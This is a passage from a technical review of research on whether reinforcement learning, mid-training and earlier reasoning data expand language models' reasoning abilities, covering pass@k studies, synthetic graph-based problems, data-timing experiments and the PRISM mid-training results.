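OctoThinker controlled only the last part of Llama's training text, and Meta has not published the rest. This missing data also affects a wider dispute about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes its existing good answers more frequent. In December 2025, three researchers studied both questions by training small models entirely on data they had generated.

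### Base models at large k

DeepSeekMath's reinforcement learning improved majority votes but not pass@k. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether this holds more widely. They sampled up to 1,024 answers per question from several Qwen2.5 models and Llama-3.1-8B, and from versions of those models that other teams had trained with reinforcement learning.

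With one answer per question, the trained versions did better. With tens or hundreds of answers per question, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, a test with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each gave 128 answers per question.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level collection. They kept 821 other problems for testing.

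| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, test problems | pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Some of the decline in pass@256 may come from overfitting. With 128 problems per step, 450 steps go through the training set about 29 times. After step 150, pass@1 rose by another 16.4 points on the training problems but only 3.2 on the test problems, and most of the fall in test pass@256 happened in that period. The run is good evidence that this training did not widen the range of problems the model could solve, but weaker evidence that reinforcement learning necessarily narrows it.

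On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 questions at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. Yue and colleagues conclude that the abilities of current models trained this way "remain bounded" by those of their base models.

Distillation was an exception. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions scored well above the base model at every k. OctoThinker's Long branch also trained on solutions of this kind, so its mid-training may have added abilities that reinforcement learning alone would not have.

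### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A model can reach the right answer by luck, and at large k it gets many chances. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore proposed a measure called CoT-pass@K, which counts a sample only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. If $D$ of $G$ samples meet this condition, then

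$$\text{CoT-pass@}K = 1 - \binom{G-D}{K}\Big/\binom{G}{K}.$$

If 10 of 1,024 samples have the right answer but only one of those 10 has sound reasoning, ordinary pass@128 is 74%, while CoT-pass@128 is 12.5%.

To check the reasoning, Wen and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from a later version of DeepSeek-R1, and had it judge each solution three times. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which another team had made from it with reinforcement learning. On ordinary pass@K, the base model caught up, as Yue and colleagues had found. With the reasoning check, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every K up to 1,024. There was much less difference on MATH500 and AMC23, and no improvement on Minerva. (The paper shows these results only as curves, so it's hard to put numbers on the gaps.)

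On one AIME 2024 problem about a rhombus on a hyperbola, the base model wrongly assumed that the rhombus was a square. It then placed the point where the diagonals intersect on the curve, although the problem puts it at the origin, and still got the correct answer, 480.

Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding only answers can improve reasoning. Let $p$ be the share of samples with sound reasoning, $\alpha$ the chance that sound reasoning leads to a correct answer and $\beta$ the chance that flawed reasoning does. In a large GRPO group, the average advantages are

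$$\hat{A}_{\text{sound}} = \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \hat{A}_{\text{flawed}} = -\frac{p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With $p = 0.2$, $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.1$, sound reasoning gets +1.46 and flawed reasoning −0.36. So training favours sound reasoning whenever it succeeds more often than flawed reasoning does. But this doesn't contradict Yue and colleagues, because the model has to produce some sound reasoning before training can favour it.

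The gap on AIME is the stronger challenge to their conclusion. Yue and colleagues had already checked for lucky answers by reading solutions by hand. On GSM8K questions that the base model answered correctly less than 5% of the time, they found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25. On similarly hard AIME 2024 questions, they found at least one for five of six, excluding an ambiguous case. These samples are small, and Qwen2.5 may have memorised some AIME 2024 questions.

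Wen and colleagues checked far more solutions, and AIME 2025 is newer than the base model's training data. But their judge is less reliable than a careful human reader, and its instructions count missing steps and incomplete justification as errors, so it may have rejected some brief but sound solutions. If base models write more such solutions, the gap is partly a difference in style. Lucky answers probably explain part of the base models' success at large k on AIME, but it is unclear how much.

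### Building problems from graphs

Both teams worked mainly with Qwen models, so they could not know which steps of a solution pretraining had already taught. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, removed this uncertainty by writing a separate set of problems for each training stage. (This is Xiang Yue, not the Yue who led the pass@k study.)

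A program first draws a dependency graph, in which each node is a quantity and an arrow from one node to another means that the second quantity depends on the first. It then chooses numbers and turns the graph into a story about zoo animals, schools or film festivals. One of their examples, slightly shortened, goes like this:

- Westhaven has 3 high schools, the same number of elementary schools, and 2 medical schools.
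- Brightford has as many medical schools as Westhaven has schools of all kinds.
- Evervale has twice as many medical schools as Brightford.
- Evervale's elementary schools equal its own high schools plus Westhaven's medical schools.
- Evervale has 22 schools. How many of them are high schools?

Three arrows lead from the numbers for Westhaven to its total, which is 3 + 3 + 2 = 8. Another leads from that total to Brightford's 8 medical schools, and the next leads from there to Evervale's 16. If Evervale has $x$ high schools, it has $x + 2$ elementary schools, so $x + (x + 2) + 16 = 22$ and $x = 2$. The problem doesn't include the rule that a city's total is the sum of its different kinds of school, so the model has to supply it.

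Zhang and colleagues measure a problem's difficulty by its number of arithmetic operations, which they count as the number of arrows in its graph. To score a solution, a program converts it back into a graph and compares it with the original. Every quantity must have the right value and depend on the right quantities, so a model that gave Westhaven 9 schools would get no credit even if it reached the correct answer of 2.

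This scoring largely rules out the lucky answers that worried Wen and colleagues. But it can be too strict, because a valid solution that leaves out one of the original quantities counts as wrong.

Zhang and colleagues trained 100-million-parameter models from scratch, using Qwen2.5's architecture. Pretraining used 10 billion tokens of problems and their worked solutions, with 2 to 10 operations per problem. At pass@128, the resulting model solved nearly all problems in this range, some with 11 to 14 operations and almost none with 15 to 20.

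### The edge of competence

Zhang and colleagues then trained copies of this model with GRPO, each on about 200,000 problems from a different range of difficulty. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, training on any of these ranges raised pass@1 but not pass@128. The original model could already solve nearly all of these problems within 128 attempts, so pass@128 had little room to improve.

The results differed beyond the pretrained range. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 by up to 42%, both on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which had not appeared at any stage of training. When the training problems had 7 to 10 or 17 to 20 operations, the reward soon stopped rising.

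Zhang and colleagues call the productive range the model's "edge of competence", and suggest finding it by selecting problems the model fails at pass@1 but solves at pass@k. Such problems still give GRPO some correct answers to learn from. As the model improves, harder problems move into this range, so they recommend repeating the selection during training. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) likewise argues that standard training can't extend a model's abilities to problems for which it never samples a correct answer.

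Zhang and colleagues believe this reconciles the two sides of the dispute. In their view, reinforcement learning looked ineffective at large k because the studies used mathematics and code that pretraining had already covered well.

That fits GSM8K and MATH500 but not the Omni-MATH run, where pass@256 on the test problems fell even though the base model had plenty of room to improve. The base model failed about 31% of those problems even with 256 attempts. The training set also contained many problems at the edge of competence, since pass@1 there was 9.9% and pass@256 was 67.2%.

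Overfitting may be part of the reason. Another possible reason is that the harder synthetic problems need only longer chains of familiar operations, whereas an unsolved olympiad problem may need a theorem or trick that the model doesn't know. Practice on problems of medium difficulty would then help with the harder synthetic problems but not the unsolved olympiad problems.

In *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026) give a theoretical reason to expect such differences. They prove that a model can learn multi-step problems efficiently from rewards for the final answer if correct intermediate steps clearly improve its chance of success. Without this advantage, training may settle on a worse way of combining the steps. Whether the advantage exists sometimes depends on the base model.

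The amount of hard material in the pretraining data also affects the gain from reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues varied the share of problems at the top of the pretrained range, then ran the same reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations. A larger share always improved the final model, but reinforcement learning added the most when the share was 20%. In that case, it added over 22 points on problems with 15 to 20 operations. A larger gain from reinforcement learning therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the pretraining was better.

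### Exposure to a new context

Next, Zhang and colleagues tested whether a model can transfer its skills to a different kind of story. During pretraining, the model saw zoo problems with 2 to 20 operations, but school problems with only two. These school problems made up 0%, 0.1%, 1% or 10% of the data. Reinforcement learning then used equal numbers of zoo and school problems of every difficulty.

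With 0% or 0.1%, the model did not learn to solve the harder school problems. With 1%, it learned to solve even those with 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by as much as 60%. The model seems to have needed to know the vocabulary and basic relationships of school problems before it could apply what it had learned from the zoo.

One per cent of 10 billion tokens is still 100 million tokens, and Zhang and colleagues tested nothing between 0.1% and 1%. The threshold also depends on the kind of problem. In another experiment, school problems made up only 0.1% of pretraining but covered every difficulty up to 20 operations, and the model did fairly well on them after reinforcement learning on zoo problems alone. A small number of varied examples can therefore help more than the same number of very simple ones.

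If pretraining had included only the simplest school problems, the reinforcement learning data had to include some school problems too. When those simplest problems made up 1% of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning produced little transfer if school problems were 1% or less of its own data. When they were 10% of the reinforcement learning data, pass@128 on school problems rose by more than 76 points.

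### Dividing compute between mid-training and reinforcement learning

Zhang and colleagues added a mid-training stage with the same next-token objective as pretraining. Four fifths of its data were problems with 11 to 14 operations, and the rest came from the range of difficulty used in pretraining, to prevent forgetting. Reinforcement learning used the same mixture of difficulties.

To compare the two stages fairly, they converted reinforcement learning into an equivalent number of mid-training tokens. For a model with $P$ parameters, ordinary training takes about $6P$ arithmetic operations per token. Reinforcement learning takes about $10P$, of which $2P$ are for generating the answer, $2P$ for running the reference model and $6P$ for the update. For $N$ problems with $r$ answers each and $L$ tokens per problem and answer, the equivalent is

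$$T_{\text{RL}} = \tfrac{5}{3}\,N\,r\,L.$$

With $r = 6$ and $L = 2{,}048$, one problem takes as much compute as 20,480 mid-training tokens, and a step with 1,024 problems takes as much as about 21 million. Fifty steps take as much as about 1.05 billion.

In the most widely quoted result, combining mid-training with reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on problems with 15 to 20 operations. But the best way to divide the budget between the two stages depended on the problems, the measure and the size of the budget, as the next table shows.

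| Operations in test problems | Measure | Total budget (tokens) | Best division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 to 14 | pass@1 | All budgets tested | 80% mid-training, 20% reinforcement learning |
| 15 to 20 | pass@1 | All budgets tested | 20% mid-training, 80% reinforcement learning |
| 15 to 20 | pass@128 | 4.2 billion | 20% mid-training, 80% reinforcement learning |
| 15 to 20 | pass@128 | 8.4 billion or more | Reinforcement learning only |

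Mid-training helped most on problems like those in its data. For harder problems, a small amount of mid-training followed by a lot of reinforcement learning usually worked better. With a large enough budget, reinforcement learning alone reached the highest pass@128, so the 10.8% advantage doesn't always hold. Perhaps the model then had enough attempts to learn what it would otherwise have learned from mid-training.

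The comparison has other weaknesses. The formula assumes that each problem and answer together filled the maximum of 2,048 tokens. If they were usually shorter, reinforcement learning received less compute than its nominal share. On the other hand, the main description pairs 1 billion mid-training tokens with 100 steps of reinforcement learning, which the same formula treats as equivalent to 2.1 billion tokens. This may be an error, because the list of configurations in the appendix gives the correct 50 steps.

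Mid-training and reinforcement learning can also give the model different amounts of information for the same compute. In mid-training, the model learns from complete, correct solutions, while in reinforcement learning it learns only whether its own answers are right. The program that generates the problems also writes their solutions automatically, but developers of real models have to get solutions from people or from another model.

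### From small models to large ones

The general pattern is more likely than the specific numbers to carry over to real models. A model seems to need some familiarity with the basic steps, and reinforcement learning works best on problems it occasionally solves. This is consistent with Yang and colleagues' decision to discard questions with fewer than two correct answers in eight. The 1% threshold and the best divisions of compute come from tiny models trained only on worked arithmetic problems in a fixed format. Pretraining in these experiments looks more like supervised fine-tuning than like training on the web, and mid-training adds harder problems of the same kind. The experiments include nothing like OctoThinker's web pages, which accounted for much of Llama's improvement.

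*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses chess to study the same stages in models of up to 1 billion parameters, ten times the size of Zhang and colleagues' models. These models trained on human games, then on synthetic reasoning, and finally on puzzles with reinforcement learning. For a given amount of reinforcement learning, pretraining loss predicted final performance well, and rewards rose faster in models pretrained on more tokens. In OctoThinker, by contrast, corpora that produced nearly the same base scores led to very different results. A likely explanation is that the chess models trained on different amounts of the same kind of data, while OctoThinker changed the kind.

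For language models, the dispute about large k continues. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong in its default answer but right after reinforcement learning. The original model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. This supports Yue and colleagues, but GSM8K is easy and the study checked only answers. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) found the opposite for models that use tools to look up information, where the trained model's lead grew as k increased. Such tasks may leave more room for new combinations of familiar steps, like the longer synthetic problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), an experimental study of hard competition problems, describes the question of new abilities as still debated in its summary of earlier research.

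The role of mid-training is also uncertain at larger scale. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) interprets Zhang and colleagues' results as evidence that mid-training can supply missing basic skills, which reinforcement learning then combines. It suggests choosing mid-training data by how well the model does after reinforcement learning rather than before. *PRISM* reports that reinforcement learning worked much better on real models after mid-training than without it.

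But a better final score doesn't by itself show that mid-training increased the gain from reinforcement learning. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) fine-tuned a model with and without mid-training, then applied the same 20 steps of GRPO to both versions. The mid-trained version started about two points ahead on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and kept that lead throughout. The advantage therefore lasted into the start of reinforcement learning, but 20 steps and one run of each version are too few to show that it would grow.

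## Does the same data do more when it comes earlier?

Zhang and colleagues divided compute between mid-training and reinforcement learning. Other researchers have moved the same data between pretraining, mid-training and fine-tuning, and have mostly found that earlier is better. If the stages differed only in name, a model should end up about equally good regardless of the stage in which it first sees a set of mathematics problems. But moving the data usually also changes the learning rate at which the model sees it and the number of times it sees each example.

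### Mixing in code and mathematics

In *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025) trained models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters from scratch, each on 128 billion tokens. The control models saw only C4, a dataset of general web text. For the others, specialised text replaced part of C4 from a certain point until the end of the run. They then fine-tuned every model separately on each of four small datasets: 5,000 Python examples, 7,500 GSM8K problems, the 1,000 LIMA examples and SciQ, a set of science questions.

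The table shows the 1-billion-parameter model's loss on held-out examples after fine-tuning, so lower is better. The other three mixtures contained instructions, general questions and answers, or carefully filtered web text.

| Fine-tuning data | C4 only | 20% code | 12% mathematics | Best of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 2.174 | 1.888 | 2.175 | 2.174 |
| GSM8K | 0.942 | 0.927 | 0.851 | 0.942 |
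| LIMA | 3.316 | 3.315 | 3.310 | 3.314 |
| SciQ | 1.858 | 1.873 | 1.876 | 1.856 |

The mixture helped substantially only when its data matched the test domain. The geometric mean probability that the model gave to the correct next token rose from 11.4% to 15.1% on Python when the mixture included code, and from 39.0% to 42.7% on GSM8K when it included mathematics. No mixture improved the results much on LIMA or SciQ.

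Liu and colleagues also started the mixtures at different times so that no dataset would repeat. Code entered after 12.6 billion tokens, mathematics after about 42 billion and the other three after about 84 billion, when the learning rate had fallen to a third of its peak. The late start may partly explain why those three had so little effect. Timing can't explain the whole pattern, because code started earliest and still didn't help with LIMA or SciQ.

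The gain on GSM8K may partly come from repeated exposure to the same questions. The mathematics mixture included OpenMathInstruct, which consists of synthetic solutions to GSM8K and MATH training questions, so the model had probably seen many of the questions before fine-tuning.

### Conflicting gradients and proximity

Liu and colleagues describe mid-training as a bridge between web text and fine-tuning data. Let $J_P$ be the loss on general text and $J_T$ the loss on the fine-tuning data. A fine-tuning step of size $\eta$ changes the general loss by about $-\eta a$, where $a = \nabla J_P \cdot \nabla J_T$ measures how well the gradients of the two losses agree. If they point in similar directions, $a$ is positive and both losses fall. If they conflict, the model gets worse at general text as it gets better at the new task. For $K$ steps, and assuming that both losses are smooth, the total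 increase in general loss satisfies

$$\Delta J_P \le \eta\,S\,R - \eta\,(a_1 + a_2 + \dots + a_K),$$

where $a_k$ is the value of $a$ at step $k$, $R$ is the distance between the fine-tuning loss at the start and its lowest possible value, and $S$ is a limit on how quickly the gradient of $J_P$ can change. A model that has already trained on mathematics starts fine-tuning on it with a smaller $R$, which makes the first term smaller.

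This is only an upper bound, so lowering it doesn't guarantee less forgetting. The evidence for the mechanism is also indirect. For example, Liu and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed the last layer's activations less in models that had already trained on code.

To predict which mixtures would help, they compared how often each token occurs in two datasets. Their proximity score is 0.4 times the cosine similarity of the token frequencies, plus 0.3 times the overlap in vocabulary, plus 0.3 times a similarity based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The proximity advantage of a mixture $M$ for a fine-tuning dataset $T$ is then

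$$\text{PA}(M \to T) = \text{prox}(M, T) - \text{prox}(\text{C4}, T).$$

The proximity advantage is positive if the mixture resembles the fine-tuning data more than C4 does. Its correlation with improvement was 0.87 for the 70-million-parameter model and weaker for larger models.

That correlation is based on only 20 pairs per model size, from five mixtures and four datasets, and at 1 billion parameters only two of the pairs changed the loss by more than 0.02. The measure also ignores word order, so a correct proof and the same words shuffled would get the same score. It can show that code prepares a model for Python better than web text does, but it probably would not distinguish two corpora of mathematical web pages, like those that led to such different results in OctoThinker.

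### Mixing compared with switching completely

Liu and colleagues also tested continued pretraining, in which the model switches entirely to specialised text near the end of training. They did this only for the two smallest models, and the table shows the results at 160 million parameters. The weighted column weights each specialised token by the learning rate when the model trained on it, as a fraction of the peak rate. That column and the token counts are calculated from the published schedule.

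| Fine-tuning data | Earlier training | Start (tokens) | Specialised tokens | Weighted tokens | Fine-tuning loss | C4 loss afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | C4 only | – | – | – | 2.314 | 5.254 |
| Python | 20% code | 12.6B | 23B | 11.5B | 2.134 | 5.079 |
| Python | Switch to code | 83B | 45B | 5.3B | 2.219 | 5.369 |
| GSM8K | C4 only | – | – | – | 1.163 | 5.308 |
| GSM8K | 12% mathematics | 42B | 10B | 3.6B | 1.114 | 5.230 |
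| GSM8K | Switch to mathematics | 105B | 23B | 0.7B | 1.159 | 5.326 |

Mixing mathematics with general text gave better results than switching to mathematics alone, with about half as many specialised tokens. Liu and colleagues conclude that keeping some general text is better than switching completely. But the mixed runs also started much earlier, when the learning rate was higher. Training on mathematics alone began when the rate had fallen to about a tenth of its peak, and it lowered the GSM8K loss by only 0.004. It must also have repeated its data almost twice, since only 12 billion tokens were available. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the general text or the earlier start made the difference.

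The last column measures forgetting. After fine-tuning, models that had switched completely were worse at general text than the control, while those trained on a mixture were better. The benefit varied with model size and task. At 1 billion parameters, the mathematics mixture lowered the C4 loss measured after GSM8K fine-tuning from 3.134 to 3.018, but at 70 million it made almost no difference. Across the experiments, mixtures that helped more with the new task also tended to preserve more general ability (correlation 0.64).

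### Start time and share

In a further experiment, Liu and colleagues varied when the code mixture started, from 12 to 105 billion tokens, and the share of code in it, from 10% to 80%. When the mixture started early, 80% code gave the lowest loss on Python, but when it started at 105 billion tokens, 80% did much worse than 10%.

A larger share of code didn't make up for a late start either. Of three schedules, 10% code starting at 42 billion tokens gave the best results, followed by 20% starting at 63 billion and 30% starting at 84 billion, even though total code rose from about 9 to 13 billion tokens. Liu and colleagues suggest that models have a "plasticity window", after which they adapt less easily to new kinds of text.

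The learning rate explains at least part of this. With tokens weighted as in the table above, the three runs had about 3.0, 2.9 and 1.5 billion tokens of code, so the model had much less opportunity to learn from code in the last run. But a low learning rate should only make late code less useful. It doesn't explain why 80% code was worse than 10% with the same late start. Starting the code at different times with the same learning rate would test the window better.

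All these results measure loss in small models, not how many problems the models solve. Liu and colleagues list larger models and reinforcement learning among the open questions in their conference slides.

### Reasoning data in pretraining, fine-tuning or both

Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), in *Front-Loading Reasoning*, worked at a larger scale and included reinforcement learning. They trained four models with 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens each. One saw only a general corpus, which already contained mathematics and code. For the other three, a fifth of the mixture was questions with reasoned answers, from one of these sources:

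- a diverse set of 336 billion tokens, 56% of it mathematics, with answers of about 550 tokens on average
- a narrow set of 1.2 million examples, 71% of it mathematics, with answers by strong models that average over 10,000 tokens
- both sets combined.

According to PaperNotes' *Front-Loading Reasoning*, an outside summary of the later conference version, the reasoning data entered only in the last 400 billion tokens. Each model trained on 80 billion tokens of it, with the narrow set repeated to reach that amount. If that is right, what Akter and colleagues call pretraining looks a lot like a long mid-training stage.

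They then fine-tuned all four models on the narrow set. They also tried twice as much fine-tuning on the model without early reasoning data, to see whether it could catch up. The table gives average scores in mathematics. The second column of scores includes AIME 2024 and 2025, so it isn't comparable with the first.

| Early reasoning data | GSM8K and MATH500, before fine-tuning | Four tests, after fine-tuning |
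|---|---|---|
| None | 47.2% | 42.8% |
| None, with doubled fine-tuning | 47.2% | 48.1% |
| Narrow | 52.6% | 50.5% |
| Diverse | 75.6% | 60.8% |
| Both | 72.4% | 64.7% |

Doubling the fine-tuning raised the late model's mathematics score by 5.3 points, but the model remained behind all the others. Akter and colleagues report in their online summary that it gained 4.09 points over all subjects, which left it 3.32 points behind even the model with narrow early data. They conclude that fine-tuning can't replace early reasoning data.

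Only the comparison with the narrow set tests the same data at different times, and there the results are closer. The early model led by 2.5 points in mathematics and 10.2 in code, but was 0.7 points behind in science. It also saw more reasoning data. If the answers averaged 10,000 tokens, the 4.8 million fine-tuning examples contained about 48 billion tokens. The late model, with doubled fine-tuning, therefore saw about 96 billion reasoning tokens, while the early one saw about 128 billion, 80 billion of them in pretraining. The other two models had much larger leads because of diverse data that the late model in this comparison never received, which shows that the data was valuable but not that it had to come early.

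### The lead after each stage

Akter and colleagues say the advantage of early reasoning data compounds. They report an average lead of about 8 points after pretraining, 9 after fine-tuning and 19 after reinforcement learning. But these averages cover different tests and different groups of models. The next table tracks scores on the same two tests for the model with both sets of early data and the model with none.

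| After | GSM8K, none | GSM8K, both | Lead | MATH500, none | MATH500, both | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 59.7% | 85.1% | 25.4 | 34.6% | 59.6% | 25.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 81.2% | 92.8% | 11.6 | 69.9% | 90.9% | 21.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 83.8% | 93.1% | 9.2 | 72.1% | 87.1% | 15.1 |

The early model's lead shrank at every stage. On GSM8K, this is partly because the early model had little room left to improve. On the much harder AIME 2024, its lead was 33.8 points after fine-tuning and 32.9 after reinforcement learning. Averaged over the four mathematics tests, reinforcement learning added 3.3 points to the late model's score and 0.2 to the early model's.

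Early reasoning data thus produced a much better final model, which solved 45.2% of AIME 2024 problems compared with 12.3% without that data, but it didn't increase the gain from reinforcement learning. This may differ from OctoThinker's result because both of Akter and colleagues' models had already been fine-tuned on long solutions, and because reinforcement learning made only one pass through the data.

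### Diversity in pretraining, long answers in fine-tuning

Before fine-tuning, the model pretrained with diverse reasoning data scored 9.1 points higher across all subjects than the one pretrained with narrow data. For fine-tuning, the narrow set worked better. When Akter and colleagues fine-tuned the three models whose pretraining included reasoning data, the models averaged 58.7% in mathematics with the narrow set and 32.3% with the diverse one. They recommend diverse data for pretraining and high-quality data for fine-tuning.

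"Quality" here may mostly mean answer length. Fine-tuning the diverse model on only those answers in the diverse set that were longer than 4,096 tokens, about 2% of the total, brought its mathematics score to 61.0%, close to the 60.8% it reached with the narrow set. However, its score for following instructions fell from 57.6% to 39.9%. Doubling the amount of unfiltered diverse data lowered the mathematics score by 4.9 points.

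Adding the narrow set to the diverse one in pretraining made no difference to the average score at first, but after fine-tuning, the model pretrained on both sets scored 4.3 points higher than the one pretrained on the diverse set alone. *Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects* explains mathematically how diverse pretraining data can build abilities that appear only in post-training. A simpler explanation is that the model pretrained on both sets had already been trained on the fine-tuning examples.

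Adding reasoning data early displaces other text, so more of it isn't necessarily better. In *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained tiny models on single facts and on chains of reasoning that used only some of those facts. A mixture worked better than either alone, and longer chains required a larger share of single facts.

### Unlimited fine-tuning for the late group

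In a third experiment, Baek, Maini and colleagues (2026, *The Finetuner's Fallacy*) mixed 300 million tokens of mathematical proofs into the pretraining of a 1-billion-parameter model, at up to 5% of 200 billion tokens. At 5%, the model sees the proofs about 33 times. They then fine-tuned this model and a control pretrained without the added proofs on the same 300 million tokens, until the loss on held-out proofs stopped falling.

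The early model's best loss was 1.5% lower, which was enough to beat a 3-billion-parameter model that was trained on the proofs only in fine-tuning. On multiple-choice versions of MATH questions, the early model scored up to 6 points higher than the control.

More fine-tuning could not close the gap because the models began to overfit after roughly five passes. Baek and colleagues argue that the general text surrounding the proofs during pretraining keeps the model from memorising them. A model can therefore benefit from many more repetitions in early training, which is an advantage of timing even though total exposure was unequal. In a test with written music instead of proofs, mixing general text into fine-tuning helped the late model but did not close the gap.

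With very little data, starting early can work worse than starting late. Baek and colleagues found that 30 million tokens of music worked better when added in the last 20 billion tokens of pretraining than when repeated throughout. With 3 million tokens, even the late start led to overfitting. Baek and colleagues did not apply reinforcement learning to any of these models.

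## PRISM: mid-training across several model families

OctoThinker showed that mid-training can make small Llama models respond to reinforcement learning, but a result from one family may not hold for others. *PRISM*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, tested seven base models from four families, putting each through the same mid-training recipe and then reinforcement learning.

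PRISM comes from IBM Research and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, and three of its seven models are IBM's Granite models. IBM Research says that the paper's lead author works on the Granite team and that IBM has applied the recipe to its next models. Because IBM has an interest in the recipe working, the results on other companies' models are more informative.

### Models, data and training

Five of the models are ordinary transformers: Granite-3.3 (8 billion parameters), Granite-4 Micro (3 billion), Llama-3.1 (8 billion), Mistral-7B and Mistral-Small (24 billion). Granite-4-H Micro (3 billion) and NVIDIA's Nemotron-H (8 billion) are hybrids that combine attention layers, in which a token can draw directly on every earlier token, with Mamba layers, which pass a compressed summary of the text from token to token. The developers may already have done some mid-training on any of the seven.

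Each model trained on about 27 billion tokens, in sequences of 8,192. PRISM compared three mixtures with the same total number of tokens: mathematics only, mathematics and code, and mathematics, code and science. The mixtures also included general web text and some chat data. Part of the mathematics came from MegaMath-Web-Pro, which OctoThinker also used, but the largest mathematical source was a dataset that NVIDIA had published for post-training. The science data consisted entirely of worked reasoning.

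Reinforcement learning followed with no separate fine-tuning stage in between. It used GRPO for 1,000 steps, each with 64 questions and 16 answers per question. The reward depended on the answer's correctness and format, with penalties for repetition and for failing to stop.

### Scores at each stage

Each cell shows the base model's score, followed by its scores after mid-training on all three subjects and after reinforcement learning. LiveCodeBench is a programming test, and GPQA-Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions with four options.

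| Model | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3 8B | 26.1 / 81.1 / 84.8 | 0.5 / 37.2 / 40.9 | 0.3 / 28.0 / 32.0 | 2.2 / 10.6 / 19.6 | 22.6 / 29.1 / 51.5 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 6.5 / 73.5 / 77.2 | 0.1 / 16.5 / 21.2 | 0.2 / 19.3 / 23.0 | 0.0 / 6.1 / 15.1 | 20.2 / 21.0 / 39.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.7 / 70.7 / 84.4 | 0.0 / 28.9 / 32.9 | 0.1 / 24.3 / 27.0 | 0.0 / 10.2 / 16.0 | 26.9 / 24.1 / 41.8 |
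| Mistral-Small 24B | 26.9 / 80.8 / 86.9 | 0.8 / 32.9 / 39.7 | 0.7 / 27.3 / 32.4 | 0.0 / 10.0 / 17.0 | 22.6 / 22.1 / 50.0 |
| Nemotron-H 8B | 49.5 / 76.6 / 84.5 | 2.1 / 19.2 / 30.0 | 2.3 / 22.8 / 28.5 | 1.2 / 13.0 / 19.6 | 4.2 / 32.0 / 41.2 |

Mistral-7B's final scores come from the *PRISM* paper, and the others come from its project page. The page's results are mostly slightly higher than the paper's for the same set-up, perhaps because the page uses the best training step for each test separately.

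In mathematics, mid-training produced most of the improvement in all five models. On LiveCodeBench, mid-training and reinforcement learning added similar amounts. On GPQA-Diamond, most of the gain came from reinforcement learning, except in Nemotron-H. That model's base score of 4.2% is far below the 25% it would get by guessing, so it must often have failed to give a valid answer. Much of its gain in science probably came from learning to answer in the required format.

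Memorised answers can't explain the gains in mathematics. PRISM also tested two models on AIME 2026, which took place after all the training had finished. During reinforcement learning, Granite-3.3's score there rose from about 33% to 37% and Mistral-Small's from about 30% to 38%. The mid-trained models scored at least as high on AIME 2026 as on AIME 2025.

The gains on MATH500 are harder to interpret because the base scores depend heavily on the test set-up. Wang and colleagues measured 20.8% for Llama-3.1-8B on the same test, about 14 points more than PRISM did. Even so, mid-training on PRISM's 27 billion tokens raised the model's score to 73.5%, while OctoThinker's recipe, with about 220 billion tokens, raised it to 43% at most. PRISM's larger gain may come from the larger share of worked reasoning in its data, though the two teams tested their models differently.

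The measured gain from reinforcement learning also depends on the limit on answer length. The scores in the table are for answers of up to 32,000 tokens. In a second test, on 200 MATH500 problems with a limit of 7,680 tokens, reinforcement learning raised the mid-trained Llama from 43.1% to 64.6%, a gain of 21.5 points compared with 3.7 at the longer limit. Mid-trained models sometimes repeat themselves without finishing, and the reinforcement learning penalised this. A good part of the larger gain may therefore come from learning to finish within the limit.

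In the second test, Nemotron-H's score fell from 66.6% to 61.6% after mid-training, whereas it had gained 27 points in the main test. *PRISM* suggests that the newly learned long reasoning conflicted with the model's tendency to answer directly. The shorter limit is a simpler explanation for the low mid-trained score, and the prompt for step-by-step reasoning may have helped the base model.

*PRISM*'s ICML abstract mentions only four of the models and reports mathematics gains of about 17 to 30 points for them. The full paper's tables show gains of 34 to 41 points for the same four, averaged over the three tests. The abstract may describe an earlier round of experiments.

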